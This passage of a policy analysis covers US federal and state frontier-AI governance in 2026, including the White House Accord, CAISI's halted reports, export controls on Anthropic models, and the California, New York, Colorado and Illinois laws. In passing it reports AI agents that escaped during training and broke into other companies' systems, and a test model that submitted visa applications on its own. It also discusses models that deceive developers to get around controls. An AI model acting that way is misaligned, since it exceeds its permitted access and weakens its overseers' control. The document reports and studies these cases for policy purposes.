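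The secrecy matters more than the three days. Smaller AI companies objected to the secrecy, and developers can hardly plan for a framework they cannot read. Protect Democracy Project, a non-profit, sued for the documents under the Freedom of Information Act and reached an agreement with the government in September. But the White House cyber office then declined to produce key documents, according to The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework*. Outsiders therefore cannot tell what the companies agreed to or whether they are keeping to it.

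The order also came without new money. The Congressional Research Service points out that the Treasury had not specifically requested funds for the clearinghouse for fiscal 2027. This is weak evidence of neglect, because the administration sent its main budget request to Congress in April, two months before Trump signed the order. The fiscal 2028 request will be better evidence.

### CAISI's new mission and the halt to its reports

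CAISI had been publishing the kind of information that the new framework keeps private. Its purpose began to change in June 2025, when Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick renamed it from the AI Safety Institute. In the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Statement from U.S. Secretary of Commerce Howard Lutnick*, he complained of censorship and regulation "under the guise of national security" and said that such standards would no longer limit innovators.

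The new mission kept more of the old work than this language suggests. CAISI would still make voluntary agreements with developers and test models for "demonstrable risks" such as cyberattacks and biological or chemical weapons. But a body set up to make AI safer would now also assess foreign AI systems and represent American interests against "burdensome and unnecessary regulation" by other governments. Hacker's term "conversion" fits this change better than "hollowing out", since CAISI never had powers over companies to lose.

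The White House restricted CAISI further in 2026. In May it told CAISI to take down an announcement that it would work with Microsoft, Google and Elon Musk's xAI. In June, officials including Sean Cairncross, the national cyber director, told CAISI to stop publishing its assessments of models while agencies carried out the executive order. CAISI continued to test models internally. *White House Reins In AI-Testing Unit as National-Security Concerns Grow*, a Wall Street Journal story in Hindustan Times, cites unnamed people familiar with the matter for both instructions.

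Security is a plausible reason for the halt, because a public ranking of models by hacking skill could help an attacker choose one. The Journal's sources also describe a struggle over jurisdiction. Cairncross and the treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, wanted security officials to have more say over evaluations, and some of their colleagues thought the order gave a new group the work that CAISI already did. Industry pressure is a poor explanation, since OpenAI lobbied to preserve CAISI's power and publicly asked for it to have more resources and responsibilities.

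Ted Budd, a Republican senator from North Carolina, objected within weeks. In a letter of 26 June to Cairncross and the president's science adviser, he asked them to let CAISI publish its research "to the extent possible" (Budd, 2026). As an example, he cited CAISI's reports warning American businesses about security flaws in models from DeepSeek, a Chinese developer. He did not object to the NSA's classified work and wanted the agency to work with CAISI. His office made the request public four days later in *Budd Calls for CAISI to Resume Publishing Research on Frontier AI Models* (Office of Senator Ted Budd, 2026).

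Budd's example shows the weakness of a complete halt, since the NSA could have kept its cyber results secret while CAISI kept publishing the unclassified evaluations that Lutnick had assigned to it. The halt also outlasted the period it was apparently meant to cover. The last dated task in the executive order was due on 1 August, but *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting to the White House*, an Associated Press story from 8 November carried by La Nación, reports that the centre had stopped publishing and that members of Congress had been asking why since August. Officials could reply that they were still implementing the order, but the order requires agencies to maintain the tests as well as develop them, so by that reasoning the halt has no end date.

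### The White House Accord

On 29 September 2026, after OpenAI and Anthropic had disclosed that their AI agents had hacked other companies, Trump and six executives signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The executives were Sundar Pichai of Google, Elon Musk of xAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic, Mark Zuckerberg of Meta, Jensen Huang of Nvidia and Greg Brockman of OpenAI. Microsoft and Amazon did not sign. Trump prefers the term "super intelligence" to "artificial intelligence" and told agencies the same day to use it where the law allows.

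The Western Journal's *White House Releases 4-Point AI Accord Signed by Trump and Industry Leaders* (2026) quotes the text at length. Each company commits itself to four "layers of controls and audits":

- It monitors what its models can do, and whether they behave as intended, during both training and use. This covers cyber, biological and chemical threats, and models that break into systems unexpectedly.
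- An internal team checks that this monitoring works and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent outside auditor or evaluator makes its own assessment of the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from the internal and external checkers and oversees the repairs.

Including training is a strength, given that the escapes of summer 2026 happened before any release. The signatories also accepted that "it may make sense to codify these steps into laws or regulations" as the technology develops.

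The accord resembles the system Congress imposed on listed companies' accounts in the Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, after the Enron and WorldCom frauds. That law also relies on internal controls, outside auditors and independent board committees. But it created a public body to inspect the auditors and made it a crime for executives to knowingly certify false accounts. Under the accord, each company picks its own auditor, and the auditor reports to the company's own board. The findings from the four layers do not go to the government or the public.

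The auditors also have no agreed method. Business Standard's *US AI accord* notes that the accord neither appoints a common auditor nor specifies how to test, and leaves the companies to develop standards together at regular meetings. The problem is partly scientific, since Sayash Kapoor, a researcher on AI evaluation, told the Associated Press that there was no standard process for testing how safely agents act in the real world. Earlier methods checked only the result, such as whether an agent had booked the right flight, and could miss a serious mistake along the way. Two auditors could examine the same model and disagree in good faith about whether its controls worked.

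In *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, Basu (2026) summed up the terms as "Press ahead, project optimism and police yourselves". In early November the administration had still not said how it would monitor compliance. On 3 December officials met the companies and agreed on dates, according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026).

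| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form the internal team and hire the outside auditor | 31 December 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | 31 December 2026 |
| Have minimum internal standards for those controls | 31 January 2027 |
| "Aim to" have the independent board committee meet to review compliance | 31 January 2027 |

The accord's published dates make it easier to judge. By February 2027, outsiders can ask each of the six companies who its auditor is and whether its committee has met. However, the White House set no penalty for missing a date and described the committee meeting as an aim. Logan Koepke of Upturn, a civil rights group, told the Associated Press that it is unclear what part the government's own testers should play if companies are to rely on internal teams and hired evaluators.

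### The Super Intelligence Force

Trump announced a Super Intelligence Force on 4 October to coordinate federal work on AI. Jay Clayton, the director of national intelligence, chairs it. The other leaders are FTC chair Andrew Ferguson, Pentagon technology chief Emil Michael and federal personnel office head Scott Kupor. Hindustan Times' *After White House accord, Trump announces formation of Super Intelligence Force* (2026) quotes Trump as saying that it would ensure America "continues to lead the World". El Cronista's *What is Trump's 'Super Intelligence Force'?* notes that the announcement gave the group no timetable, stated authority or role in enforcing the accord.

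The force adopted a charter at its first official meeting, on 15 October. This started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for deciding how the government should handle the technology. Stan (2026) reports in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* that Clayton and Cairncross lead a working group on the accord. Michael will build a system through which companies warn the government early about breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (tricks for getting past a model's safeguards). The president's science advisers will write a report on cyber and biological risks and on the control of models.

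The force's first case concerned an Anthropic test model that had submitted visa applications. The force's leaders warned companies that they would not tolerate late notification or a failure to take responsibility. No federal AI law requires a company to report such an incident, so the force has no specific penalty to apply. Companies still have some reason to heed the warning, because Ferguson's agency can investigate them and Michael's department buys from them.

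According to a White House account of the October meeting, the members did not discuss new laws or rules. Clayton has said that the force will examine existing law and consider what Congress could do. His model is finance, where regulators such as the Federal Reserve worked with the industry to develop ways of measuring risk. But those regulators had statutory authority, and a bank that disliked the result could not simply withdraw. Trump has ruled out federal AI regulation and issued an order against state AI laws in December 2025, so Clayton's inquiry may not lead to legislation.

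### Testing by consent in Britain

Britain shows how much a government can achieve through voluntary agreements when it takes the work seriously. A developer gives AISI early access to a model, and its staff look for dangerous abilities, try to break the safeguards and report back. The developer then decides what to fix, when to release the model and how much to report in its system card, the document on risks and tests that companies publish with a new model.

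The results are useful. Transformer's *Making CAISI the AI agency we need* found that OpenAI's card for GPT-5.6 and Anthropic's card for Mythos and Fable each listed several vulnerabilities that AISI had discovered and none that CAISI had. AISI is much better funded than CAISI, but Transformer also attributes the difference to AISI's standing within government. AISI's chief technology officer, Jade Leung, advises the prime minister on AI, and the institute works with the National Cyber Security Centre.

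AISI has no compulsory powers. In September 2026 Anthropic released a model that the institute had not evaluated. No British law required the company to wait for AISI, so there was no breach to investigate or penalise. A regulator with statutory powers could have demanded the model or an explanation. AISI could have complained publicly, but with some risk of losing access to the next model.

The arrangement can survive a single untested release, because developers gain from free expert testing and many will continue to want it. But they are least likely to agree to testing when a launch is urgent and they expect bad results, which is when the public most needs an outside check.

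### Speed, access and flexibility

Governments can defend these arrangements by arguing that without them there would often be no safeguard at all. Within months of the incidents that exposed the danger, Trump's accord dealt with agents that escape during training, while Britain still had no bill and the EU's AI Act did not clearly cover such cases.

Voluntary agreements can also give testers information that legislation might not, since companies may share less if every disclosure could lead to a fine. The NSA can also change its threshold for covered models as soon as its tests show that the old one is wrong, while changing a threshold written into a statute may require another vote.

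These advantages are smaller in practice than they sound. The White House got its signatures in September but took another 65 days to agree on dates, the first of which fell 93 days after the signing. Flexibility also let officials cut the review period from 90 days to 30 before Trump signed the order, and stop CAISI's reports without a vote or a public explanation. Such measures don't necessarily last either, as the fate of Biden's order showed.

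The best argument for a voluntary agreement is that it can lead to law. Officials and companies try out a set of controls and learn which ones work, and the legislature then makes those compulsory for everyone, including the firms that did not sign. The president's refusal to regulate conflicts with this plan, although the accord's sentence about codification fits it.

### Export controls and "presidential regulation"

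The Trump administration has sometimes intervened directly with AI companies. In June 2026, the Commerce Department imposed export controls on Anthropic's Mythos and Fable models, and the company had to suspend access to them. Officials also delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 before approving it. These actions affected frontier developers more immediately than any voluntary agreement has.

The department did have a statute to rely on, though not one about AI safety. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 gives it power over most commercial exports and lets it require licences for goods, software and technology that matter to national security. Releasing controlled technology to a foreign citizen inside the United States can count as an export, which may help explain how an export rule could cut off domestic users as well. Wilful violations carry up to 20 years in prison. Congress also exempted decisions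 under the Act from the usual public consultation requirements and from much ordinary judicial review.

The June executive order did not prevent any of this. Its ban on compulsory licensing applies only to powers that someone might read into its own section on frontier models, so it does not limit the department's separate authority over exports.

Critics call this way of governing "presidential regulation". The president's circle decides case by case which models companies may offer, with no published rules on what would lead to a block. Transformer's account supports the critics, attributing the action against Anthropic to a contest for influence among people close to the president, including Bessent, the chief of staff Susie Wiles, the former AI adviser David Sacks and several business leaders. CAISI seems to have tested the model a few days before it went offline, but its findings had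 little effect on the decision.

The administration was also in a feud with Anthropic at the time, so it is hard to know whether another company with the same model would have been treated the same way. A published threshold would have let outsiders compare the two cases. Amos Toh of the Brennan Center for Justice, a legal policy institute, argues that treating model safety as a national security matter favours secrecy and executive discretion over consumer protection, privacy and civil rights. He told the Associated Press that officials should explain such decisions in public.

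Supporters of the action can answer that a model with advanced cyber abilities was already in use and that Congress had given officials no better tool. If the danger was as serious as they believed, waiting for legislation would have been reckless. This is a good defence of emergency action in June, but a weaker one of having no general rule six months later.

The threat of export controls also makes the government's 30-day review less voluntary. A developer that has watched Anthropic lose access to its own market has a strong reason to accept the review. It also has a reason to keep quiet about an alarming result, since the review could give officials grounds to block the model. The Congressional Research Service suggests that Congress consider how the action against Anthropic will affect companies' compliance. A statute could reduce the incentive to keep quiet by fixing in advance what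 a developer must disclose, what result would justify a block and how the developer could appeal.

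## Laws narrowed before they take effect

Congress has passed no statute on frontier AI, but California, New York and Illinois have. Colorado had already passed a law on other uses of AI. Three of these four states ended up with much weaker laws than their legislatures had first approved. Lawmakers raised thresholds, narrowed definitions, cut fines and moved start dates, and in New York and Colorado they replaced the whole text. News reports tend to mention only that a bill passed, so seeing how it was weakened requires comparing the versions clause by clause.

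### California's second attempt

Governor Newsom vetoed SB 1047 in September 2024 and signed SB 53 a year later. State senator Scott Wiener wrote both bills, which address the same disasters: weapons that could kill many people, large cyberattacks, and serious crimes by AI systems that act with little human supervision. *Senate Bill No. 1047* (California Legislature, 2024) and *SB 53* (GovBuddy, 2025), which reproduces the final text of the later bill, differ mainly in what they require developers to do about those risks.

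| Clause | SB 1047 (vetoed 2024) | SB 53 (signed 2025) |
|---|---|---|
| Models covered | Over 10²⁶ computing operations in training, at a cost above $100 million, and some costly fine-tuned versions | Over 10²⁶ operations, including later fine-tuning, at any cost |
| Developers with the full duties | All that train such a model | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Before training | Secure the model, be able to shut it down, adopt a safety protocol | No separate duty |
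| Before release | Test the model, and do not release it if the risk of critical harm is unreasonable | Publish a summary of the risk assessments |
| Outside audit | Every year from 2026 | None, but the developer says how far it used outside evaluators |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 15 days, or 24 hours if lives are in imminent danger |
| Highest fine | 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training, then 30% | $1 million per violation |
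| Other liability | The attorney general can also seek damages and court orders | The Act adds only the fine, and other laws still apply |
| Changes to the threshold | A state agency, by regulation | The legislature, after yearly advice from officials |

SB 53 nominally covers more models because it has no cost test. But a start-up that spends a billion dollars on training and sells almost nothing would escape most of the law's duties. It would still have to publish basic facts about each model and report serious incidents, but the law sets no fine for failing to do so, because its clause on fines mentions only large developers.

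The biggest loss is the ban on unsafe releases. Under SB 1047, the attorney general could have asked a court to decide whether a company had taken reasonable care. SB 53 requires a large developer to publish a framework describing how it decides when a model is dangerous and what it does then. The state can fine a developer for not following its framework. But the developer writes the framework, and can change it at any time if it publishes the new version and a justification within 30 days.

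The definition of a reportable incident also became narrower. Suppose an AI agent escapes from a test and breaks into another company's computers without injuring anyone, much as OpenAI's agents did in July 2026. SB 1047 would probably have required a report, because it covered any behaviour that a user had not requested and that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm. Under SB 53, loss of control counts only if it causes death or bodily injury. Since nobody was hurt, the developer would have to report the escape only if the model had deceived it to get around its controls, the deception had materially increased the risk of catastrophe, and the test had not been designed to provoke such deception.

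For an expensive model, SB 1047's fines were at least fifty times SB 53's maximum of $1 million. If the computing power for a training run cost $500 million, SB 1047 allowed a fine of $50 million for a first violation and $150 million for a later one. A company with revenue of $20 billion a year takes in $1 million in about 26 minutes. SB 53 is broader in that it allows fines for a missing document before anything goes wrong, while SB 1047's percentage fines applied only when a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety.

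SB 53 is also more exposed to what Hacker calls drift, because its computing threshold is harder to update. SB 1047 would have required a state agency to revise the threshold every year. Under SB 53, the Department of Technology can only recommend a revision, and the legislature has to pass another law to adopt it.

### Whether SB 53 is hollow or a first step

Critics can point to how much the second bill lost before it passed. According to CSIS, legislators added a duty to hire outside evaluators in July 2025 and removed it before the final vote. An analysis by the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025) lists other late changes. The highest fine fell from $10 million to $1 million, contractors lost whistleblower protection, and companies no longer had to publish risk assessments of models they use internally. Companies instead send confidential summaries to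 the state's Office of Emergency Services.

Newsom's stated reason for the veto does not explain these cuts. Longterm Wiki's *SB 1047* says he objected that the bill covered models based on their size and cost, when the danger depends on how people use them. Yet he signed SB 53, which has the same computing threshold and adds a test of the company's size. He could reply that a crude threshold does less damage when the duties attached to it are light.

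After vetoing SB 1047, Newsom commissioned a report from outside experts, which appeared in June 2025. CSIS says the report emphasised transparency and proposed that independent experts test models. SB 53 closely follows the recommendation on transparency but lets developers decide whether to use independent testers.

*Governor Newsom signs SB 53, advancing California's world-leading artificial intelligence industry* (Governor of California, 2025) argues that the law can "boost innovation and protect public safety" at the same time. A better argument, given in the bill's preamble, is that the major developers already published safety frameworks voluntarily, but not all of them gave consistent or sufficient information. SB 53 makes publication compulsory and lets the state punish a company that breaks its own published rules, whereas nobody can enforce the White House Accord in that way.

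Wiener also had limited room to ask for more, and a bill limited to disclosure had a better chance than a broader one. Anthropic, trade unions and AI safety groups supported SB 53, but the committee's analysis records that the Silicon Valley Leadership Group and the Chamber of Progress opposed even the reduced bill. The California Chamber of Commerce and two technology associations opposed it unless legislators made further changes. IAPP's *With SB 53, California puts AI disclosure requirements on the map* says that broader state AI laws have struggled against business resistance and federal discouragement.

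SB 1047 never became law, so SB 53 didn't remove any existing protection. SB 53 is a modest law passed after an open rejection, and calling it a "first step" is fair if further steps follow. Newsom called it a blueprint for other states, according to Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53*, and New York and Illinois have since used much of its design. The small fine is the hardest part to defend. A higher maximum would have cost a compliant company nothing, and most of the duties, such as publishing a document, are clear enough that an honest developer is unlikely to break them by accident.

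The Department of Technology must make its first recommendations on the law's definitions by 1 January 2027. If it finds the threshold out of date and the legislature does nothing, the critics' case will be stronger.

### New York's replacement text

Both houses of New York's legislature had already passed a stronger version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act when the governor asked for changes. An early print of the bill by the New York State Legislature required annual independent audits and protected whistleblowers, but the version passed in June 2025 contained neither provision. It still banned developers from releasing a model that created an unreasonable risk of "critical harm". Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*, a law firm's note, gives the bill's definition of this as death or serious injury to at least 100 people, or at least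 $1 billion in damage.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the Act on 19 December 2025 on the condition, according to the law firm Davis Polk, that the legislature pass amendments she had already agreed with its leaders. The amending law (New York State Legislature, 2026), which Hochul signed on 27 March 2026, repeals the Act's main article and replaces it with a new one under the same title. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes the result as a substantial overhaul that closely follows SB 53.

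| Clause | As passed in June 2025 | Final text of March 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Developers with the full duties | Those that have spent over $100 million on computing power to train frontier models | Those with revenue above $500 million a year |
| Smaller models trained on a frontier model's output | Covered | Covered only if they pass the general threshold |
| Release of a dangerous model | Banned if the risk is unreasonable | No ban |
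| Link between developer and harm | The harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's acts, and those acts a "substantial factor" | The developer's acts need only contribute materially |
| Incident reports | Within 72 hours | Within 72 hours, for a different list of incidents |
| Highest fine | $10 million, then $30 million | $1 million, then $3 million |
| Registration | None | Every two years |
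| Start | 90 days after signature | 1 January 2027 |

The *Guide to the RAISE Act* is the source for the original fines and start date. The June version should, by its own terms, have taken effect on 19 March 2026, eight days before Hochul signed its replacement. The stronger text may therefore have been in effect for about a week, too briefly to matter.

Hochul said in her memorandum that the original version would impose broad duties "without adequate specificity", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *NY Overhauls Transparency and Governance Requirements for Frontier AI Developers* (2026). Her criticism of the ban was fair, because the law did not say how much risk was unreasonable. But a regulator could have defined that in detailed rules, and vagueness in the duties doesn't explain a 90 per cent cut in the fines.

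Matching California is a stronger justification. A company that has to follow two similar laws can spend less on lawyers and more on the work itself, and states with similar rules give Congress less reason to complain about a patchwork. But legislators could have adopted California's wording for the frameworks and still kept the ban on dangerous releases.

Some of the changes made New York's RAISE Act stricter. The Future of Privacy Forum's *SB 53 RAISE Act Comparison Chart* (2026) notes that the new text dropped the demanding test of whether a developer had caused a harm. New York also requires more than California in places. A company's framework must describe "in detail" how it handles each risk, and the company must report an incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California.

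Andrew Gounardes, the Act's sponsor in the state senate, defended the June version by comparing it to seatbelts and airbags (Gounardes (2025)). The final law is closer to a requirement that carmakers publish their crash tests. It keeps the RAISE Act's name but removes its one substantive limit on what a developer may release, which fits the definition of hollowing out. In exchange, New York gained a better way to find out what developers are doing.

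### The new office in New York

From 1 January 2027, a large developer must file a disclosure statement and pay its share of the cost of oversight to build, release or operate a frontier model in New York. The statement names the company's main owners and three people officials can contact. A developer that does not file, or files false information, faces a penalty of $1,000 a day, or $365,000 a year. The Act therefore lets New York bar an unregistered developer from operating, but gives it no comparable power over a registered developer with a dangerous model.

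A new office in the Department of Financial Services, which regulates banks and insurers, will keep the register and receive incident reports. The Act does not set the office's budget or staff size, but it has the department divide the full cost of running the law among the large developers.

Charging the companies should protect the office from the kind of flat budget that Congress gave CAISI. The office may still have too few engineers, because state officials decide how many to hire and must compete with AI companies' salaries. The office also depends on the state's attorney general to sue a company over a missing framework or an unreported incident.

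The office could restore some of what the amendments removed by writing rules that require companies to publish or report more, for example after a serious incident. Its rulemaking powers concern information, so it could hardly use them to bring back the ban on unsafe releases. Its first annual report, due from January 2028, must include any changes to the law that the office recommends.

Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* presents the later start date as more time for developers to prepare. The largest developers needed that time least, because a California law with nearly the same wording had required them to publish frameworks from January 2026. New York had a stronger reason for the delay, because it had to set up an office, a register and a levy.

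### Colorado's law on high-risk AI

Colorado's AI Act of 2024 concerned "high-risk" systems rather than frontier models. These systems help decide who gets a job, a loan, a home or medical care, whatever the size of the model behind them. Their developers, and the businesses using them, would have had to take reasonable care to prevent discrimination. The businesses would also have had to assess the effects of their systems, tell people when AI contributed to a decision and let them appeal unfavourable decisions.

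Governor Jared Polis signed the Act in May 2024 but asked legislators to improve it before it was due to take effect on 1 February 2026. They failed to agree on changes in the 2025 regular session and again in a special session that August, when they postponed the Act to 30 June 2026. In May 2026, they replaced it with a narrower law that takes effect on 1 January 2027.

The replacement drops the general duty to prevent discrimination and the requirement to assess a system's effects. It still requires notices to the people affected, explanations of unfavourable decisions, and a chance to correct wrong data and request human review. Discrimination in hiring or lending remains illegal under older laws, so the main loss is the duty to look for it in advance.

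Businesses had reasonable complaints about the original Colorado law. A small employer that bought a hiring tool might know too little about its design to assess it properly. But legislators could have limited that employer's duties and left the developer's in place. The European Union at least cited missing technical standards when it postponed its high-risk rules. Colorado used its extra time mainly to renegotiate the law, and nobody in the state ever had to comply with the original version.

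### Preparation or delay

A stronger law can also have a late start date. Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, requires large developers to have an independent audit every year, a requirement that California and New York both considered and dropped. The audits begin only in 2028, according to Jonathan Tam of the law firm Baker McKenzie.

Preparation periods and delays both leave time before a rule takes effect, but they leave different evidence. A preparation period is normally in the law when it passes, and it gives someone a job to finish before the start date, such as writing an audit standard. The rule then takes full effect without another vote. In a delay, legislators move a date that companies and officials had already planned for, often without requiring anyone to produce anything in the meantime. They may then reopen the text before the new date arrives, as Colorado's legislators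 did.

Illinois appears to have set a preparation period. Its legislators chose 2028 from the start, about 17 months after the signature. SB 1047 would have allowed a similar wait, about 16 months between its passage and the first audits, but California's rules for auditors would not have been due until a year after the audits began. By 2028, auditors in Illinois will also have two years of frameworks and release reports to examine, published under California's current law.

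The best argument that 2028 is too late is that six of the companies promised in the White House Accord to hire outside auditors by 31 December 2026, so they can evidently find auditors a year before Illinois requires them to. But auditors still lack an agreed method for testing AI agents, and an early audit without one might reassure the public more than it should. The extra year will be worthwhile if somebody uses it to write the method.

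Illinois's start date for audits also gives opponents all of 2027 to seek the requirement's removal, and the history of audit clauses elsewhere suggests that they will try. CSIS reports that a similar clause in a Michigan bill, which is far from passing, may be removed, as California's was. If Illinois legislators postpone the audits without naming any unfinished preparation, or repeal the requirement before the first audit, the preparation period will have become a delay.

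New York's officials had real work to do before January 2027, but the later date came with a weaker law. Lawmakers could have given the new office the same nine extra months to prepare for the June 2025 text.

The table compares each state's current law with an earlier text: the vetoed SB 1047 for California, the June 2025 bill for New York and the 2024 Act for Colorado. Illinois had no earlier frontier law, so its row uses California's SB 53.

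| State | Removed or reduced | Kept | Added |
|---|---|---|---|
| California | Ban on unsafe releases, shutdown duty, annual audits, large fines, duties on operators of big computing clusters | 10²⁶ threshold, written safety plan, incident reports, some whistleblower protection | Release reports, summaries of risks from internal use, fines for breaking one's own framework |
| New York | Ban on unsafe releases, coverage of small models trained on large ones, 90% of the maximum fine, the early start | Published safety plan, 72-hour deadline for incident reports | Registration, an office paid for by developers, power to require more disclosure |
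| Colorado (high-risk uses) | General duty to prevent discrimination, assessments of a system's effects, two start dates | Notices, explanations, human review | No major new duty |
| Illinois | No major duty | Published safety framework, risk assessment, risk reduction | Annual independent audits from 2028 |

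## Blocking state laws while Congress passes none

Congress could override Illinois's audit requirement before 2028. Under the US constitutional doctrine of pre-emption, a valid federal law overrides any state law that conflicts with it, and Congress can forbid states to regulate a subject at all. If Congress passes its own rule at the same time, developers exchange a state duty for a federal one. But if it removes the state rules first and never agrees on a replacement, developers have no duty, and those who supported the removal can still say they favour one national standard.

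Republicans in Congress have twice tried to block state AI laws. In 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a ten-year moratorium on such laws from a budget bill. *GOP lawmakers try again to preempt state enforcement of AI laws* (Quinlan, 2025) reports that Republicans were circulating new wording against state laws that November. An attempt to attach pre-emption to the annual defence bill then failed too, according to Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026).

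### One audit under a floor and a ceiling

A federal rule can override state law as a ceiling or a floor. A ceiling prevents states from demanding more than the federal rule does, while a floor sets a minimum and allows stricter state laws. The table shows how each would affect Illinois's yearly outside audit.

| What Congress does | How often a large developer in Illinois needs an audit |
|---|---|
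| Nothing | Every year, under state law |
| Bars state audit rules and passes none of its own | Never |
| Requires an audit every two years, as a ceiling | Every two years |
| Requires an audit every two years, as a floor | Every year, under state law |
| Requires an audit every six months, as a floor or a ceiling | Every six months |

A federal floor and a federal ceiling have the same immediate effect if the federal rule is at least as strict as every state's. California would gain from a federal audit requirement either way, since its own law has none. But a ceiling also prevents states from adopting stricter rules later. If auditors found in 2030 that yearly checks missed serious problems, Illinois could require more frequent checks under a floor but would have to wait for Congress under a ceiling.

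### The executive order of December 2025

On 11 December 2025 President Trump signed executive order 14365, which told federal agencies to act against state AI laws. An executive order cannot cancel a state law by itself, as Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, objected at the time (Lau, Tolentino and colleagues, 2026, *December 2025 US Tech Policy Roundup*). Mondaq's *Inside The DOJ's New AI Litigation Task Force* contrasts the order with airline deregulation, in which Congress itself barred states from regulating fares and routes. Without such a statute, the administration has to persuade courts to strike down state laws or persuade states to give them up.

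The order's main instructions had these results.

| Instruction | Due | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The Justice Department forms a task force to challenge state AI laws | 10 January 2026 | It formed one on 9 January, and joined a lawsuit against Colorado in April |
| The Commerce Department sets conditions that deny some broadband money to states with "onerous" AI laws | 11 March 2026 | States threatened to sue |
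| The FTC explains when federal consumer law overrides state AI laws | 11 March 2026 | It asked for comments on a draft statement on 1 July |
| White House advisers propose a national framework to Congress | None | The White House published one on 20 March |

The task force's "sole responsibility" is to challenge state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *DOJ Launches Task Force to Challenge State AI Regulations* (2026). It can argue that a law is unconstitutional, for example because it burdens trade between states, or that existing federal regulations already override it. (The department created another AI task force in November 2026, but that one coordinates cases about the misuse of AI, as Dille (2026), in *Justice Department creates new task force to police AI misuse*, reports.)

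The broadband condition concerned a $42.5 billion programme to extend internet access. The order barred states with onerous AI laws from receiving the programme's "non-deployment" funds, which pay for things other than building networks. It also told other agencies to consider similar conditions on their grants. Colorado's attorney general threatened to sue. By June the administration's campaign had stalled, according to Broadband Breakfast's *AI Preemption Battle Lands in Congress With Substantive Discussion Draft* (2026).

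The only state law the administration challenged in court had little to do with frontier AI. Elon Musk's xAI sued Colorado on 9 April 2026 over its law on high-risk uses of AI, and the Justice Department joined the case two weeks later. National Law Review's *DOJ Intervenes in Lawsuit Challenging Colorado's 'Algorithmic Discrimination' Law* (2026) reports the department's argument that the law compelled and authorised discrimination by race and sex, partly because it exempted systems that companies use to increase diversity. Colorado replaced the law on 14 May, before any court had ruled. *Trump administration targets state AI laws over ideology* (Sequeira, 2026) points out that Colorado had already repealed the law when the FTC's draft statement of 1 July used it as an example of one that federal rules might override.

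The lawsuit probably strengthened those in Colorado who wanted a narrower law, but it cannot be the main cause of the change, because legislators had first postponed the law four months before Trump's order. The order did not deter New York or Illinois from completing their frontier laws in 2026. Its effect on other states is harder to judge, because legislators who decide not to introduce a bill to avoid a federal lawsuit leave no record of the decision.

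The administration said it wanted a single light standard that would lower costs for start-ups and help American companies compete with China. David Sacks, then Trump's AI adviser, said the administration would leave state laws on children's safety alone. CBS News' *DOJ creates task force to challenge state AI regulations* describes an internal memo that gives the same reason as the public statements, that AI companies should be "free to innovate without cumbersome regulation".

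The administration offered little in place of state laws. Its March 2026 framework asked Congress to protect children, restrain electricity prices, respect intellectual property, prevent censorship and teach Americans to use AI, according to Associated Press' *Beyond Nvidia, Democrats set their sights on preventing AI’s worst harms* (2026). None of these aims would have replaced a duty under a state frontier law to publish a safety framework or report a loss of control.

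### The FRONTIER Act, from a freeze to a floor

On 4 June 2026, Jay Obernolte, the Republican behind the bill to make CAISI permanent, and Lori Trahan, a Democrat from Massachusetts, made a more serious offer in a 269-page draft called the Great American AI Act. It would have barred state laws "specifically regulating the development" of AI models for three years, as Roll Call's *Bipartisan AI draft proposes three-year preemption of state laws* (2026) reported, but let states regulate how people use AI. Developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue would have had to publish safety frameworks, report serious incidents and hire licensed auditors every six months. The draft would also have given CAISI $300 million over three years, ten times its existing budget.

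*Frequently Asked Questions* (Office of Lori Trahan, 2026) describes the draft as a way to "elevate" the best state laws into national standards. That is fair for the safety duties, but the bar on state laws would also have displaced a California law that makes developers publish summaries of their training data, and parts of another on watermarks for AI-generated content.

Unions, consumer groups and a House Democratic commission on AI opposed the draft within hours. In *Congress Should Do Something*, Bullock (2026) called it the best federal framework for frontier safety so far, but "net-negative as written" because it overrode so much state law. The draft's federal audit and transparency duties would have expired after three years, but so would its bar on state laws, so states could have regulated again if Congress let the duties lapse.

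Obernolte and Trahan introduced the safety provisions as a separate bill, the FRONTIER Act (H.R. 9925), on 23 July. U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) narrows the bar on state laws to three subjects: what developers disclose about catastrophic risks, outside audits of how they manage those risks, and incident reports. States could still protect children, set rules for their own use of AI and apply general laws such as those on consumer protection. Office of Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) says the clause targets the frontier laws of California, New York and Illinois. The summary gives no expiry date, so the bar may have become permanent, although Roll Call's *AI threats confront a Congress far from erecting guardrails* (2026) still described a three-year bar in September.

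In several respects the July bill is stronger than the state laws it would displace:

- The federal duties would begin at revenue of $50 million over three years, far below California's threshold, if the developer had also spent at least $1 billion on AI in that time.
- The maximum fine of $1 million per violation, the same sum as California's, would apply again for each day the violation continued.
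- A developer would have to report any loss of control over a model, even if nobody was hurt. That would probably have covered the escape of OpenAI's agents in July 2026, which California's definition largely misses.
- The largest developers would need a licensed outside body to assess continuously whether they had reduced the risks enough, in addition to the yearly audit of whether they followed their own frameworks.

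The commerce secretary could also suspend a model that presented an "imminent catastrophic risk". A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one up to 90. Renewal would require a new finding, and the developer could demand a hearing. The bill would make this the only way for any federal official, including the president, to restrict a model on that ground. It would therefore replace part of the case-by-case "presidential regulation" of June 2026 with a published procedure and an appeal.

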